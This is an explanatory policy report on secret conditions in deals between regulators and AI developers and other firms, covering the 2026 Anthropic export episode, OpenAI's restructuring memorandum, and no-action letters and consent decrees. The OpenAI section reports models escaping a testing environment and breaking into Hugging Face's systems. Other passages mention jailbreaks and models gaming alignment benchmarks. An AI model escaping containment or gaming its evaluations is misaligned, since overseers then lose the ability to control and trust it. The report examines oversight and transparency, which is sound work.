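# Secret Conditions in Agreements Between Regulators and AI Developers

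## What a negotiated safety condition is and who can check it

A negotiated safety condition is a term that a company accepts in a deal with a public authority, usually in exchange for permission, leniency or the end of a dispute. Regulators of securities markets, polluters and consumer businesses have made such deals for decades, and governments have recently made them with developers of advanced artificial intelligence (AI). A secret condition is one that the public cannot read. Public verifiability is the ability of people outside the agreement to learn its terms and check whether the company keeps them.

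The US Commerce Department and Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, made a deal of this sort in June 2026. On June 12 the department sent Anthropic an "is-informed" letter. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes it as a directive to obtain an export licence before giving any foreign person access to two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company suspended both models for everyone because it could not reliably check nationality in real time. The department withdrew the requirement on June 30, and Fable 5 became available again the next day.

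Outsiders know in outline what Anthropic promised. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) summarises a letter, seen by Reuters, in which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick listed three commitments: to detect and address security risks, to cooperate with the government on protocols for current and future models, and to report malicious activity. Anthropic published a longer list of its own. Outsiders cannot learn from either list which protocols the two sides have in mind or when Anthropic must follow them. *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Spencer Fane, describes the company as bound by "commitments whose specific terms remain undisclosed" and under threat of renewed controls if officials perceive a breach.

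### Why regulators negotiate

One reason to negotiate is speed. A US agency that wants a general rule must usually publish a draft, collect comments and respond to them, which can take years. The Commerce Department and Anthropic settled 18 days after the order.

A general rule also needs something to measure, and the measures available for AI are weak. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that there are no settled methods for testing whether increasingly powerful systems might try to undermine human control, and that companies do not make standardised claims about risk that others could cleanly verify. Even for the narrower problem of jailbreaks, which are techniques for bypassing a model's safeguards, Anthropic acknowledges that the industry has no agreed way to grade severity. Negotiators can work around this gap by agreeing on a repair to one model without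 first deciding what counts as safe for all of them. In June the repair was a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. Anthropic trained it to block the jailbreak that had prompted the government's order.

A government can obtain by agreement what it lacks the power to order. Litigation is expensive for both sides, and a regulator with doubtful legal authority has particular reason to avoid it. Just Security, a legal forum, makes this point about the executive order of June 2, 2026, which set up a voluntary system for reviewing advanced models before release. According to its analysis, the administration could not lawfully have made such review mandatory without an existing statute or a new one from Congress.

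The regulator gives up a penalty, a lawsuit or a restriction, or at least promises to hold it back. In return, the company agrees to act in ways, or provide access or information, that the law might not otherwise require. Anthropic offered government testers early access to certain new models and their safeguards, help from its technical staff during testing, and computing power for government research. It got its product back on the market at a sensitive time, as it had recently filed for a stock market listing that open hostility with the administration could have obstructed (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*).

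These bargains are often lopsided. Spencer Fane reports that Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply with the June 12 order, and argues that directives backed by criminal penalties make a nominally voluntary system coercive. The bargains also affect companies that took no part in them. Commerce explains many of its export restrictions in the Federal Register, the US government's official journal, but it negotiated this agreement privately and left "no clear guidance for the next company", according to Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*. Axios' *Trump's shadow AI policy* describes a wider pattern of intervening case by case without clear rules.

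### Six things that can be secret

An agreement is rarely secret in every respect or public in every respect. Six things can be open or closed independently of one another:

- the existence of the agreement;
- its terms, meaning what the company must do and by when;
- its parties, together with anyone else the agreement names, such as approved customers;
- the evidence of compliance, such as test results, incident logs and audit reports;
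- findings of breach;
- the response to a breach, which can run from a private warning to a lawsuit.

Anyone can now read a summary of Anthropic's promise to report malicious activity, for example, but the summary does not show how many reports the company has filed, whether any were late, or whether officials have ever decided that a late report broke the promise. If an official responded to a breach by reprimanding the company over the telephone, nobody outside the company and the government would know. The public might well notice if Commerce reimposed the licence requirement, because users could lose the model.

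A document's existence can also be public while its terms are secret. The administration reportedly finalised its framework for voluntary review before release in early August 2026 and declined to publish it, according to Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. An annex can have a similar effect on a smaller scale. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* first reported a June 26 letter in which Lutnick allowed certain "trusted partners" to use Mythos 5 again and identified them in an Annex A. Bove put their number at over 100 companies and federal agencies but did not name them. Lutnick also reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), so a reader with the main text and an old copy of the annex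 could still be wrong about who has access.

Enforcement can also be visible without the reasons for it being public. Anyone could see that Fable 5 had gone offline on June 12, but the Atlantic Council points out that the government publicly disclosed no specific threat.

### Three audiences

Secrecy also depends on the audience, because the regulator, cleared reviewers or legislators, and the general public can each know very different amounts about the same agreement.

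The regulator normally knows the terms because it negotiated them. It does not automatically know whether the company keeps them, since much of the evidence is on the company's own systems. Confidentiality can make a company more willing to share that evidence, but fear of punishment can discourage it. The Atlantic Council warns that developers may stop sharing information with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, if that information can trigger enforcement.

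Cleared reviewers see confidential material on condition that they do not pass it on. The best-documented recent example in AI is a private arrangement with no regulator involved, but there too the reviewers know things the public does not. Anthropic gave METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, extensive non-public data so that it could assess how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the reviewers could share their highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence they had found most informative for those conclusions. METR kept the right to disclose that material had been redacted and whether its findings depended on it, so readers can at least see roughly where the gaps are.

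Review terms can differ considerably, even between the same two organisations. An earlier and lighter review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), relied solely on the company's internal report. Anthropic could veto publication or redact any passage, but it made no redactions. Readers know this only because METR disclosed the terms.

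Legislators may have the same access as the reviewers or only as much as the public. In November 2026 Liam Byrne, who chairs the business committee of the UK House of Commons, wrote to Anthropic about the redactions in METR's assessment. White (2026), the company's head of UK and Ireland, replied on December 4 that it could not give the committee the unredacted report or the omitted information, because the material was commercially sensitive and could accelerate other developers. This left the committee with no more access than the public, and White accepted that "this makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". In Washington, Rep. Liccardo's office (2026) published a letter to Lutnick, sent six days after the June order, about the questions the order raised for the wider AI industry.

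A law could require the government to inform legislators. The Atlantic Council proposes that the government should have to make a written finding of broad, ongoing harm before it suspends public access to a widely used model, and deliver that finding to the commerce and intelligence committees of both chambers of Congress within 48 hours. The committees could then question officials about the evidence, even if parts of it stayed classified.

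The public has only what the two sides publish, what journalists obtain, and what people can get through the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), the US law that gives a right to agency records, subject to nine exemptions.

### Safety and safety assurance

A system's safety depends on how likely it is to cause harm and how much harm it would cause. Safety assurance is justified confidence that the system is safe enough. A model may be safe even though nobody can demonstrate it, and people may have unjustified confidence in a model that is dangerous.

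How much assurance people can have also depends on what evidence they hold. Anthropic reports that its new classifier blocks the technique behind the June dispute in over 99% of cases. If that figure is right, the protection works whether or not anyone can read the agreement, so a secret condition can make a system safer. But it cannot easily give outsiders good grounds for believing that it has. CAISI's researchers tested the safeguards and presumably have detailed results. The public has a sentence in Anthropic's announcement saying that the researchers "agree that they are extraordinarily strong". Spencer Fane repeats this as the outcome of an independent test, which it may well have been, but the account of the test comes from Anthropic, whose safeguards were being tested.

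METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) is an example of second-hand assurance. Reviewers with access to a private version of Anthropic's report agreed with the company that catastrophic risks from its models as of July 15 were low. They also thought it plausible that the models had by then crossed the company's early warning threshold. Both judgements matter to anyone deciding how far to rely on the company's own process. Members of the public can adopt METR's view if they trust METR, but they cannot reconstruct it from the evidence.

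Publishing the terms of an agreement would not close this gap. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for third-party verification of developers' safety claims, argues that meaningful assurance requires independent access to non-public technical and organisational information, whereas most outside assessments today rely on public material. Even inspectors with that access may not reach a clear answer. Cotra notes that it is hard to tell whether a model scores well on alignment benchmarks, which test whether it behaves as intended, only because training taught it to game them. METR likewise found that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Secrecy therefore does more harm here than in a field with settled tests. One competent inspector may be enough to confirm a plain pass or fail, but when a result needs interpretation, people who cannot see it cannot propose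 a different reading.

### The instruments

Regulators and companies record their bargains in several legal forms.

A no-action letter is a statement by agency staff that they will not recommend enforcement if the facts and conditions stated in it hold. A consent decree is a settlement that a judge enters as a court order. An agency's own consent order is a similar settlement made without a judge. In a deferred prosecution agreement (DPA), prosecutors file charges and drop them later if the company meets set conditions. Both civil and criminal settlements may provide for a monitor, an outside person who checks and reports on the company's compliance.

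The forms specific to AI are looser. A voluntary commitment is a company's safety pledge that no statute requires and no court order enforces. A testing agreement is a contract or memorandum that gives a government body access to a developer's models for evaluation. The release conditions of 2026 are harder to classify because Anthropic's commitments look voluntary, but Commerce can respond to a breach by imposing a binding licence requirement.

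The table gives the usual position in the United States, with one British contrast.

| Instrument | Legal force | Does a judge review it? | Is the text normally public? | Is compliance evidence normally public? | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No-action letter | Weak: a staff position that generally does not bind the agency's leadership or the courts | No | Often, though practice varies by agency | No | The company loses the letter's protection, and the agency may pursue the original conduct |
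| Consent decree | Strong: a court order | Yes, before entering it | Yes, on the court record, unless the judge seals part | Sometimes, through court filings | Contempt proceedings, penalties or stricter terms |
| Agency consent order | Strong: a binding agency order | Usually only if a dispute over it reaches court | Usually | In part, often with redactions | Civil penalties or a court action |
| DPA | A contract, with criminal charges behind it | In the US, only narrowly; in the UK, a judge must approve the terms | Usually | Rarely; monitors' reports usually stay confidential | Prosecutors may extend the agreement or pursue the charges |
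| Voluntary commitment | Little or none by itself | No | Usually, because the company announces it | Only what the company chooses to release | Bad publicity; possibly a deception claim if the pledge misled consumers |
| Testing agreement | Depends on its wording | No | Often only a summary or announcement | Selected results at most | Usually the end of cooperation or of access |
| 2026 release condition | Unclear for the promise itself; strong for the export control behind it | No advance review | No; outsiders rely on leaks and announcements | No | Commerce may reimpose the licence requirement |

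The word "normally" covers many exceptions. A public decree can refer to a confidential schedule, and an agency that usually withholds test results can decide to release them. But at least the text of the older instruments tends to be public, so an outsider can say what the company must do even without knowing whether it has done it. For testing agreements and the 2026 release conditions, outsiders often don't have the text.

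## No-action letters and statements of no objection

A company unsure whether a new product would break the law can ask a regulator's staff in advance. If the staff are satisfied, they may answer with a no-action letter. US financial regulators publish most of these letters, so they show how much outsiders can check when they have the text, and what a regulator can still keep out of it.

### From request to withdrawal

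The company first writes to the regulator, describing what it wants to do, naming the legal provisions that worry it and usually offering to stay within certain limits. Judge Duncan (2023), in *Clarke v. Commodity Futures Trading Commission*, describes a 2014 request from Victoria University of Wellington in New Zealand to the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates US derivatives markets. The university wanted to run PredictIt, a website where people would trade on the outcomes of political events. It proposed to operate the site without profit, cap each trader's investment at $850 and admit no more than 5,000 traders to any one contract.

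Staff then examine the request and may negotiate over it. If they agree, they issue the letter, and the facts and promises in the request become its conditions, along with any that staff add. Staff do not have to decide whether the product is lawful, or even accept the company's data.

The protection is narrow. A CFTC letter binds only the division that issued it, and only the recipient may rely on it. Staff at the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) offered still less protection in their *No-Action Letter* (2017) to the lending company Upstart, writing that it did not bind the Bureau and that they did not intend any court or other agency to defer to it. A state regulator or a rejected borrower could still have sued Upstart.

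A letter of this kind stops applying automatically if the company misstated the facts or breaks a condition, and staff can then recommend action over its past conduct. Staff can also withdraw a letter from a company that has kept every promise if they think the public interest requires it. In Upstart's case, staff planned to explain their grounds and hear the company's response before any revocation, and to make the revocation public.

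### What the publication rules leave out

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, has had a rule on publishing no-action letters since 1970. The current version, *Publication of interpretative, no-action and certain exemption letters and other written communications* in the Code of Federal Regulations, requires the SEC to make each written request and reply public as soon as practicable after the staff respond. A company can ask the SEC to delay publication for up to 120 days after the reply, but it must give reasons. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) applies the same limit to its own letters.

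If SEC staff refuse to delay publication, the company has 30 days to withdraw its request. If it withdraws, it gets no answer and the request stays unpublished in the Commission's files, so the published letters are not a full record of what companies have asked. The rule also excludes correspondence about the accuracy of registration statements and other filings, and applications to keep filed information confidential. It covers only written communications, so if a lawyer learns by telephone that staff would refuse a request, there is nothing to publish.

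Test results and reports that the company sends after it has its letter fall outside the rule too.

### Upstart's confidential plan

Upstart supplies banks with a machine learning model that approves and prices personal loans. The model uses education and employment history alongside ordinary credit data. This may help people with short credit histories borrow, but it may also disadvantage some groups. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act prohibits lenders from discriminating by race, sex, age and certain other characteristics, and lenders had little guidance on how to show that such a model complied. On September 14, 2017, CFPB staff told Upstart that they had no present intention to recommend action against its model under the act. This was the Bureau's first no-action letter, and it was to last three years.

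The Bureau published both the letter and Upstart's request. But the letter made Upstart's protection depend on a "confidential Model Risk Management & Compliance Plan" that the company had agreed with the staff. The public could see that Upstart had to follow the plan, but not what the plan said.

The evidence was similarly divided, according to Relman Colfax, a law firm that later monitored Upstart's model under a separate agreement. In its public request, Upstart compared average interest rates for a sample of its borrowers, which were 16.7% under its own model and 23.4% under a hypothetical conventional one. It also stated that its tests had found no unlawful disparate impact, which means unjustifiably worse outcomes for a protected group, but it gave the test results only to the Bureau.

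The Bureau released more in 2019. According to the CFPB's *An update on credit access and the Bureau's first No-Action Letter*, the plan had required Upstart to assess risks to consumers, and Upstart had been comparing its model with one that used traditional credit data and no machine learning. Upstart's model approved 27% more applicants, and average interest rates on approved loans were 16% lower. Approvals rose by 23% to 29% in every race, ethnicity and sex group tested. They roughly doubled for borrowers with credit scores from 620 to 660.

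These would be large benefits. But Upstart ran the simulations itself, and the Bureau did not replicate them and needed Upstart's agreement to share them. The Bureau also reported that results for minority, female and older applicants showed "no disparities that require further fair lending analysis under the compliance plan", but readers would have needed the plan to know how large a disparity had to be to require that analysis.

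The second letter, in November 2020, was somewhat more open because the public could read an outline of what it required. It depended on a new Model Risk Assessment Plan, which also contained confidential material, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB issues new no-action letter to Upstart* (2020). Upstart had to give the Bureau documentation of its model, test the model and its variables for adverse impact, check its accuracy for different groups, report the results and research less discriminatory alternatives.

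Outsiders learned much more from a private dispute. In February 2020 the Student Borrower Protection Center, an advocacy group, reported on loan quotes it had obtained from Upstart's website for hypothetical graduates with the same income, job status and savings. A graduate of Howard University, a historically Black institution, would have paid $3,499 more over the life of the loan than a graduate of New York University. Upstart attributed about half of the differences in the group's study to changes in its model and in the credit report used for the test. Upstart also changed how the model treated schools. That December it agreed with the group and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund that Relman Colfax would test the model and publish reports.

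Relman Colfax's last report, *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2024), describes significant approval disparities for Black applicants in an earlier version of the model. The firm also identified an alternative that it thought would probably have been workable and less discriminatory. Upstart adopted nearly all of the firm's recommendations, but they could not agree on how to decide when an alternative performs well enough.

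The 2019 results may still have been accurate. Upstart had tested whether its model produced greater disparities than a conventional one, and both models could have disadvantaged Black applicants. Relman Colfax also stresses that a disparity does not by itself prove a legal violation. But anyone could read the firm's methods and Upstart's objections to them and form a view, whereas the Bureau's summary did not give readers enough information to do so.

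The no-action letter ended because of its notification condition. On April 13, 2022, Upstart told the CFPB, as the letter required, that it intended to add a significant number of new variables to its model. The CFPB wanted time to evaluate them. On May 27, Banking Dive reports, Upstart asked to shorten the letter's term to 18 months, which would effectively end it immediately. The CFPB terminated the letter in June. Upstart could then change its model without waiting for the CFPB, although the Equal Credit Opportunity Act still applied.

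By then Upstart had held no-action letters for almost five years. Yet the Bureau stated in its termination order that it "has not performed the analysis necessary to conclude" whether the model violated the act. Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB issues order terminating Upstart no-action letter* (2022) quotes this passage and the Bureau's explanation that keeping the letter in place responsibly would have required more rigorous monitoring. The Bureau worried that the public might take the letter as an endorsement. An important weakness of confidential reporting is that people may assume a regulator with private evidence has reached a conclusion from it when it has not.

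The Bureau was also losing interest in such letters. It had adopted its no-action policy in 2016 and revised it before the second Upstart letter. In May 2022 it replaced its innovation office and called the no-action programme ineffective. Its press office nevertheless told Consumer Finance Monitor that the programme still existed and that the Bureau was taking new applications.

### PredictIt and the unexplained withdrawal

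The CFTC's Division of Market Oversight granted Victoria University's request for a no-action letter in October 2014. The letter required the university to keep the market nonprofit and give researchers access to the data, among other conditions, and the division reserved the right to end the arrangement at its discretion. In August 2022 the division withdrew the letter. It told the university that it had not complied with the terms, but did not identify which ones. It also directed that the remaining contracts close by February 15, 2023.

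People who operated the market, traded on it or used it for research sued, but the university did not. The agency argued that a court could not review the withdrawal, comparing it to a decision about whether to prosecute. In July 2023 the US Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit rejected that argument by two votes to one.

Duncan, writing for the court, concluded that the letter was a licence under administrative law because the university had sought permission before putting significant resources into the market. The court held that withdrawing the letter was a final decision, because nobody inside the agency could hear an appeal and the withdrawal had legal consequences for those who had relied on the letter. It also found that the withdrawal was probably "arbitrary and capricious", the legal term for agency action without adequate reasons. The division had issued a replacement letter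 with some reasons in March 2023, but the court treated these as a justification after the fact, according to Brookings' *How betting platform PredictIt's legal struggle could hamper regulators*.

The court did not decide whether PredictIt had broken the terms, because the missing explanation was enough for an injunction. The public, written conditions still mattered, because anyone could compare them with the withdrawal and see that the division had alleged violations without naming one. If the terms had been secret, the university could still have sued, and a judge could have read them in private. But the traders and researchers who actually brought the case would have found it much harder to know that they had one.

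Other courts may not follow this reasoning. The ruling concerned only a preliminary injunction. Judge James Ho, who agreed with the result, wrote that he knew of no other appeals court that had treated a no-action letter or its withdrawal as final agency action, and that some had held the opposite, Courthouse News reports. The decision might also have survived if the commissioners had made it instead of their staff. A regulator that expects to be sued whenever it withdraws a letter may issue fewer of them.

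### OpenAI's restructuring

In October 2025 the attorneys general of California and Delaware made a related kind of agreement with OpenAI, a statement of no objection, in which an authority agrees not to oppose a transaction if the company meets certain conditions. OpenAI, which began as a nonprofit, wanted to turn its business arm into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. Attorneys general supervise charities, so both had to decide whether the nonprofit would get a fair deal and keep to its mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity.

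OpenAI had proposed to end the nonprofit's oversight of the business, but after pressure from both offices it agreed to keep the nonprofit in control. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received a stake of about 26% in the company, according to Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025), and can appoint the corporation's directors.

The main safety terms appear in the California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025):

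- On safety and security issues, the corporation's directors must consider only the mission, and not the financial interests of shareholders.
- The Safety and Security Committee, which belongs to the nonprofit's board, oversees how OpenAI develops and deploys models. It can halt a release even if the model falls within the applicable risk thresholds.
- The committee's chair cannot be a director of the corporation, but can attend its board meetings and receive the information that its directors get.
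- OpenAI must continue to take measures to mitigate risks to teenagers and others.

Delaware secured closely matching commitments, summarised in the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). The terms specify who makes decisions about safety and what they may consider, but not how much danger is acceptable. OpenAI's own framework guides its decisions about when a model is safe to release. The company could therefore comply with the whole memorandum and still release a dangerous model if the committee misjudged it.

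The California agreement is firmer than a no-action letter because neither side can end it alone and the Superior Court in San Francisco resolves disputes. But it similarly depends on the company's account of the facts. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, agreed not to object on condition that OpenAI's information was accurate and complete, and his office said it was relying solely on that information and on OpenAI's representations. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, hired independent lawyers and a financial adviser to help analyse the transaction.

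California published the signed memorandum in full. One clause states that it contains all the terms and that no other understanding is binding. Outsiders have no such assurance about the Commerce Department's 2026 letters to Anthropic. But some of the memorandum's terms refer to documents that the public cannot read. The committee draws its powers from a resolution that the nonprofit's board passed in September 2024 and from a contract that gives it the right to approve the corporation's actions on safety and security. A second contract governs the staff, technology and other resources that the corporation must provide to the nonprofit.

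Not For Private Gain's *Sept. 2026 Update* (2026), written by lawyers and campaigners who regard the restructuring as a loss for the public, notes that the second contract is unpublished and that OpenAI has revealed nothing about the approval right. It also asks OpenAI to release the board resolution. Without these documents, outsiders do not know what OpenAI counts as a safety and security issue, so they cannot tell when it needs the committee's approval. Upstart's public letter had much the same problem because its most detailed requirements were in another document.

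The attorneys general can learn considerably more. OpenAI must give California the approval contract, any material amendments to it, and advance notice of material changes to the committee's authority. The nonprofit must give at least 21 days' notice before it consents to a change of control, a change to the corporation's mission or a significant reduction in its own rights. Senior members of the corporation must be available to meet California officials every quarter, and members of a nonprofit board committee twice a year. OpenAI must provide timely information about its operations for these meetings. Not For Private Gain found nothing public about how often the meetings are held or what the participants discuss.

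The public is entitled to a report at least once a year on the corporation's progress towards its mission. OpenAI writes the report, and the memorandum does not require the report to describe the committee's decisions or any breaches. The first report was due around late October 2026.

### How a breach would become known

Outsiders can check some of the terms. OpenAI had a year to ensure that a second director served only on the nonprofit's board. *OpenAI Report Card*, another critical review, records that the appointment of the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano on September 9, 2026 met this condition about six weeks before the deadline. If OpenAI had missed the deadline, anyone who followed its board appointments could have noticed.

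It is much harder to check whether directors ignored shareholders' interests when making a safety decision. The public knows about the committee's work mostly from a lawsuit, *Musk v. Altman*. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, testified in May 2026 that it had formally requested two delays to models and had caused others by asking for more information. This is good evidence that the committee uses its powers, but the public does not know when or why it sought the delays.

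A harder test of the memorandum came in July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a testing environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. On June 27, OpenAI staff had linked suspicious activity to the evaluation but advised that it did not need to be stopped. Not For Private Gain cites the incident in rating OpenAI "potentially noncompliant" with the requirement to consider only the mission.

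The incident was a serious safety failure but is weak evidence of a breach of that term. Directors may have put safety first but supervised badly, or they may not have known about the earlier warning signs. Nobody has publicly established whether the company told the committee about them. OpenAI has said the committee will oversee its investigation.

The attorneys general are better placed to discover breaches, but the memorandum does not require OpenAI to report them or California to announce any it finds. It also sets no penalty. Court filings would probably reveal a dispute, but if officials raised the problem at a quarterly meeting and OpenAI quietly corrected it, the public might never learn of the breach.

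## Consent decrees and commitments made binding

California's memorandum with OpenAI is a contract, and a court becomes involved only if the two sides have a dispute. A consent decree, by contrast, takes effect only after a judge approves the settlement, normally on the public record.

### From negotiation to contempt

The government and the company negotiate in private, and may do so before the government sues or in the last days before a trial. Once they agree, the government files the proposed decree with its complaint or adds it to the existing case. The company typically does not admit that it broke the law. The judge can question the parties, suggest changes or refuse to enter the decree, but cannot impose terms that the parties have not accepted. The government can also withdraw its consent. In an antitrust case described in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Competitive Impact Statement*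 (2017), the court could enter the judgment only if the government had not done so.

After that, the company usually reports to the government on its compliance. Some decrees also provide for a monitor, as many criminal settlements do, or for a trustee with a narrower job such as selling a business. If the government believes the company has broken a term, it can ask the judge to find the company in contempt. The judge may then order the company to comply, fine it until it does, or add new obligations. Outsiders generally cannot make this request, even if the decree is meant to protect them. They may be able to spot a breach of a public decree, but they usually depend on the government to act on it.

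The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection and competition law, can make a settlement binding without a judge. Its staff negotiate an agreement with the company, and the commissioners vote on whether to accept it provisionally. The agency publishes the agreement with a short explanation, takes public comments for 30 days, and then decides whether to make the order final. Courts mostly become involved if the company breaks the order, because the government has to sue to collect civil penalties.

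### What the Tunney Act puts on the record

Congress has set stricter rules for antitrust settlements. In 1971 the Nixon administration let the conglomerate ITT keep an insurance company it had acquired, and ITT later faced accusations that it had offered to help finance the 1972 Republican convention in return. *Mocking the Public Interest* (2012) recounts that Congress passed the Tunney Act in 1974 out of concern that corruption could taint such settlements and that courts routinely rubber-stamped them.

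The procedure, set out in the U.S. Code's *Title 15*, has several parts:

- The government files the proposed judgment in court and publishes it in the Federal Register at least 60 days before it takes effect.
- With it, the government publishes a competitive impact statement. This explains the case, the terms, any unusual circumstances behind them and their expected effect on competition. It must also evaluate the alternatives that the government "actually considered".
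- The government makes available any other documents that it considered determinative in forming the proposal.
- Anyone can comment during the 60 days, and the government must publish a response.
- Within ten days of the filing, the company must give the court a description of its communications with federal officials about the proposal, including those of its lobbyists. It must later certify that the description is complete.
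- The judge must decide whether entering the judgment is in the public interest.

These rules require much more than publishing the text. The impact statement should show what the government gave up, and the company's disclosure should show who asked for those concessions. But the government decides which documents were determinative, and the company compiles its own list of contacts. The list also leaves out conversations between the company's lawyers in the case and the Justice Department when no one else takes part.

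### How closely judges look

The judge's review is weaker than the words "public interest" suggest. In 1995 a trial judge refused to approve a decree on how Microsoft licensed its operating system, partly because the decree did not cover other practices that worried him. The federal appeals court in Washington reversed him in *United States v. Microsoft*. It held that a judge must assess the decree against the complaint the government chose to bring and may not look for other violations. Part of the opinion suggested that judges should reject a settlement only if it would make a mockery of the judicial function.

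In 2004, Congress declared that limiting judges to that test would misread the Tunney Act, and it required them to consider the listed factors, which had been optional. But the same amendment made clear that judges do not have to hear evidence or let anyone else join the case.

*SEC v. Citigroup* (2014) is the leading case outside antitrust law. A judge in New York had rejected a $285 million settlement over a mortgage-linked investment because Citigroup had not admitted the facts, so he could not tell whether the terms were fair. The appeals court disagreed, holding that a judge should check that a decree is lawful, clear, free of collusion or corruption, and resolves the actual claims, but cannot require the agency to prove its allegations. A court could therefore approve a decree over an unsafe AI system without anyone establishing in public how dangerous the system had been.

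### The policy against confidential settlements

Section 50.23 of the U.S. Department of Justice's *Title 28* regulations commits the department not to enter into final civil settlements or consent decrees with confidentiality provisions, and not to seek or support the sealing of such documents. It allows exceptions in "rare circumstances", but a senior official must personally approve each one, staff must document the reasons, and the confidentiality provision must be as narrow as possible. The department's *Compromising And Closing*, a chapter of its manual for government lawyers, repeats the prohibition.

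A court may refuse secrecy even if the parties want it. If the public has a constitutional right of access to a record, a judge can seal it only for a compelling reason and must seal no more than necessary, according to the Federal Judicial Center's *Sealing Court Records and Proceedings*.

The policy is a useful model for AI agreements, but it would not cover most of them. It applies to civil matters in which the Justice Department represents the government, so it would not normally reach a deal that another agency negotiates for itself, such as the Commerce Department's deal with Anthropic. It covers the final settlement but not the test results or reports that a company later submits under it. It gives outsiders no right to sue if officials ignore it. Because it restricts confidentiality clauses, it also does little about promises that the parties leave out of the written settlement.

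### Hewlett Packard Enterprise and the alleged side deal

A recent merger case tested the Tunney Act against an allegation of that kind. Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE) agreed in January 2024 to buy Juniper Networks for $14 billion. The Justice Department sued a year later to block the purchase, alleging that the two companies were the second and third largest US suppliers of wireless networks for large organisations and, together with Cisco, held over 70% of the market. In June 2025, less than two weeks before the trial was due to start, the parties filed a proposed judgment. It would require HPE to sell Instant On, a networking business aimed mainly at smaller customers, and license the source code for some of Juniper's AI network management software.

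Press reports soon alleged that HPE had used lobbyists close to the administration to go over the heads of the antitrust staff. In July the department fired two of the Antitrust Division's leaders, Roger Alford and William Rinner, for what it called insubordination. Alford publicly accused two senior officials of having "perverted justice". Several commenters on the settlement suspected a side deal in which HPE had promised to invest in American jobs in exchange for the government dropping the case. The attorneys general of 12 states and the District of Columbia joined the case to oppose the settlement and spent almost three months gathering evidence.

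According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion for Entry of Final Judgment* (2026), HPE first offered an "Invest in America Plan" in April 2025, promising to invest more than $70 billion in the country over five years. A version from early May described commitments on visas, educational grants and US jobs as material terms of the settlement and legally binding. Antitrust officials told HPE that its proposals would not protect competition. On June 4 Rinner said in a speech that the division would not negotiate "'relief' off-the-books that cannot be justified in federal court". HPE then went to the department's leadership, which took over the talks.

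At 4:54 a.m. on June 27, HPE sent the department a draft that still contained the investment plan, along with a promise not to raise prices and a $70 million fine for breaking that promise. The judgment that the parties filed less than 24 hours later included neither the plan nor the promise. Officials may have rejected both, and an HPE executive testified that he assumed they had dropped the price promise to avoid setting a precedent. HPE told the court that "there is no side deal" on American jobs. Judge Casey Pitts recorded this denial but made no finding on whether it was true. The evidence in his ruling shows that HPE was still proposing the investment plan on the last day, but not that the parties kept it as a private agreement.

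The judge found two violations of the Tunney Act. HPE and Juniper had certified a list of contacts that left out the lobbyist Arthur Schwartz's conversations with two senior Justice Department officials. The list also omitted meetings that Schwartz and an HPE executive had with the deputy director of the CIA and a senior Pentagon official. HPE argued that the national security discussions were not about the settlement, but the Act covers any communication "concerning or relevant to" it.

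The government committed the other violation by listing a full trial in its impact statement as the only alternative it had considered. It had also considered broader divestitures, the investment plan and the price promise. The government answered that the Act requires it to disclose only the final options open to it at the time of settlement. Judge Pitts rejected this reading and noted that the investment plan and the price promise would have qualified even under the government's own standard. HPE had sent the department a draft of the impact statement on the evening of June 27. Rinner testified that officials changed nothing significant in it except to remove the price promise.

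On August 12, 2026 the judge nevertheless approved the settlement. He reasoned that the violations had harmed nobody in the end because the states had brought the missing information to light. He accepted that the merger might well reduce competition. Instant On had about 0.1% of the relevant market by one estimate, and he expected the remedies to help only to a limited extent. But the Act does not stop the government from dropping a case, and the merger would then have gone ahead with no conditions. He concluded that a weak settlement was in the public interest compared with that outcome. He also denied requests to seal anything that his ruling cited.

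The resulting decree is fairly easy to check compared with the agreements described so far. It lasts ten years. HPE must send the government monthly affidavits on how it is carrying out the terms. If HPE does not sell Instant On promptly, a trustee takes over the sale and reports monthly to both the government and the court. The government can seek contempt penalties for violations, even for some time after the decree expires.

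Daily Journal's *HPE-Juniper ruling raises questions about future of Tunney Act* (2026) reports that legal experts wondered whether the Act still had any practical effect. Ghosh's *HPE-Juniper Settlement Teaches Key Tunney Act Lessons* counts the Act's continued viability among the lessons of the case. The Act did produce disclosure, but only because the states investigated. Judge Pitts had discretion to keep them out, and he wrote that without them the public would never have known that the department's leaders overrode the antitrust staff. The ruling also gives companies little reason to disclose more next time, because an omission will probably stay hidden unless somebody intervenes, and the intervention may then cure it.

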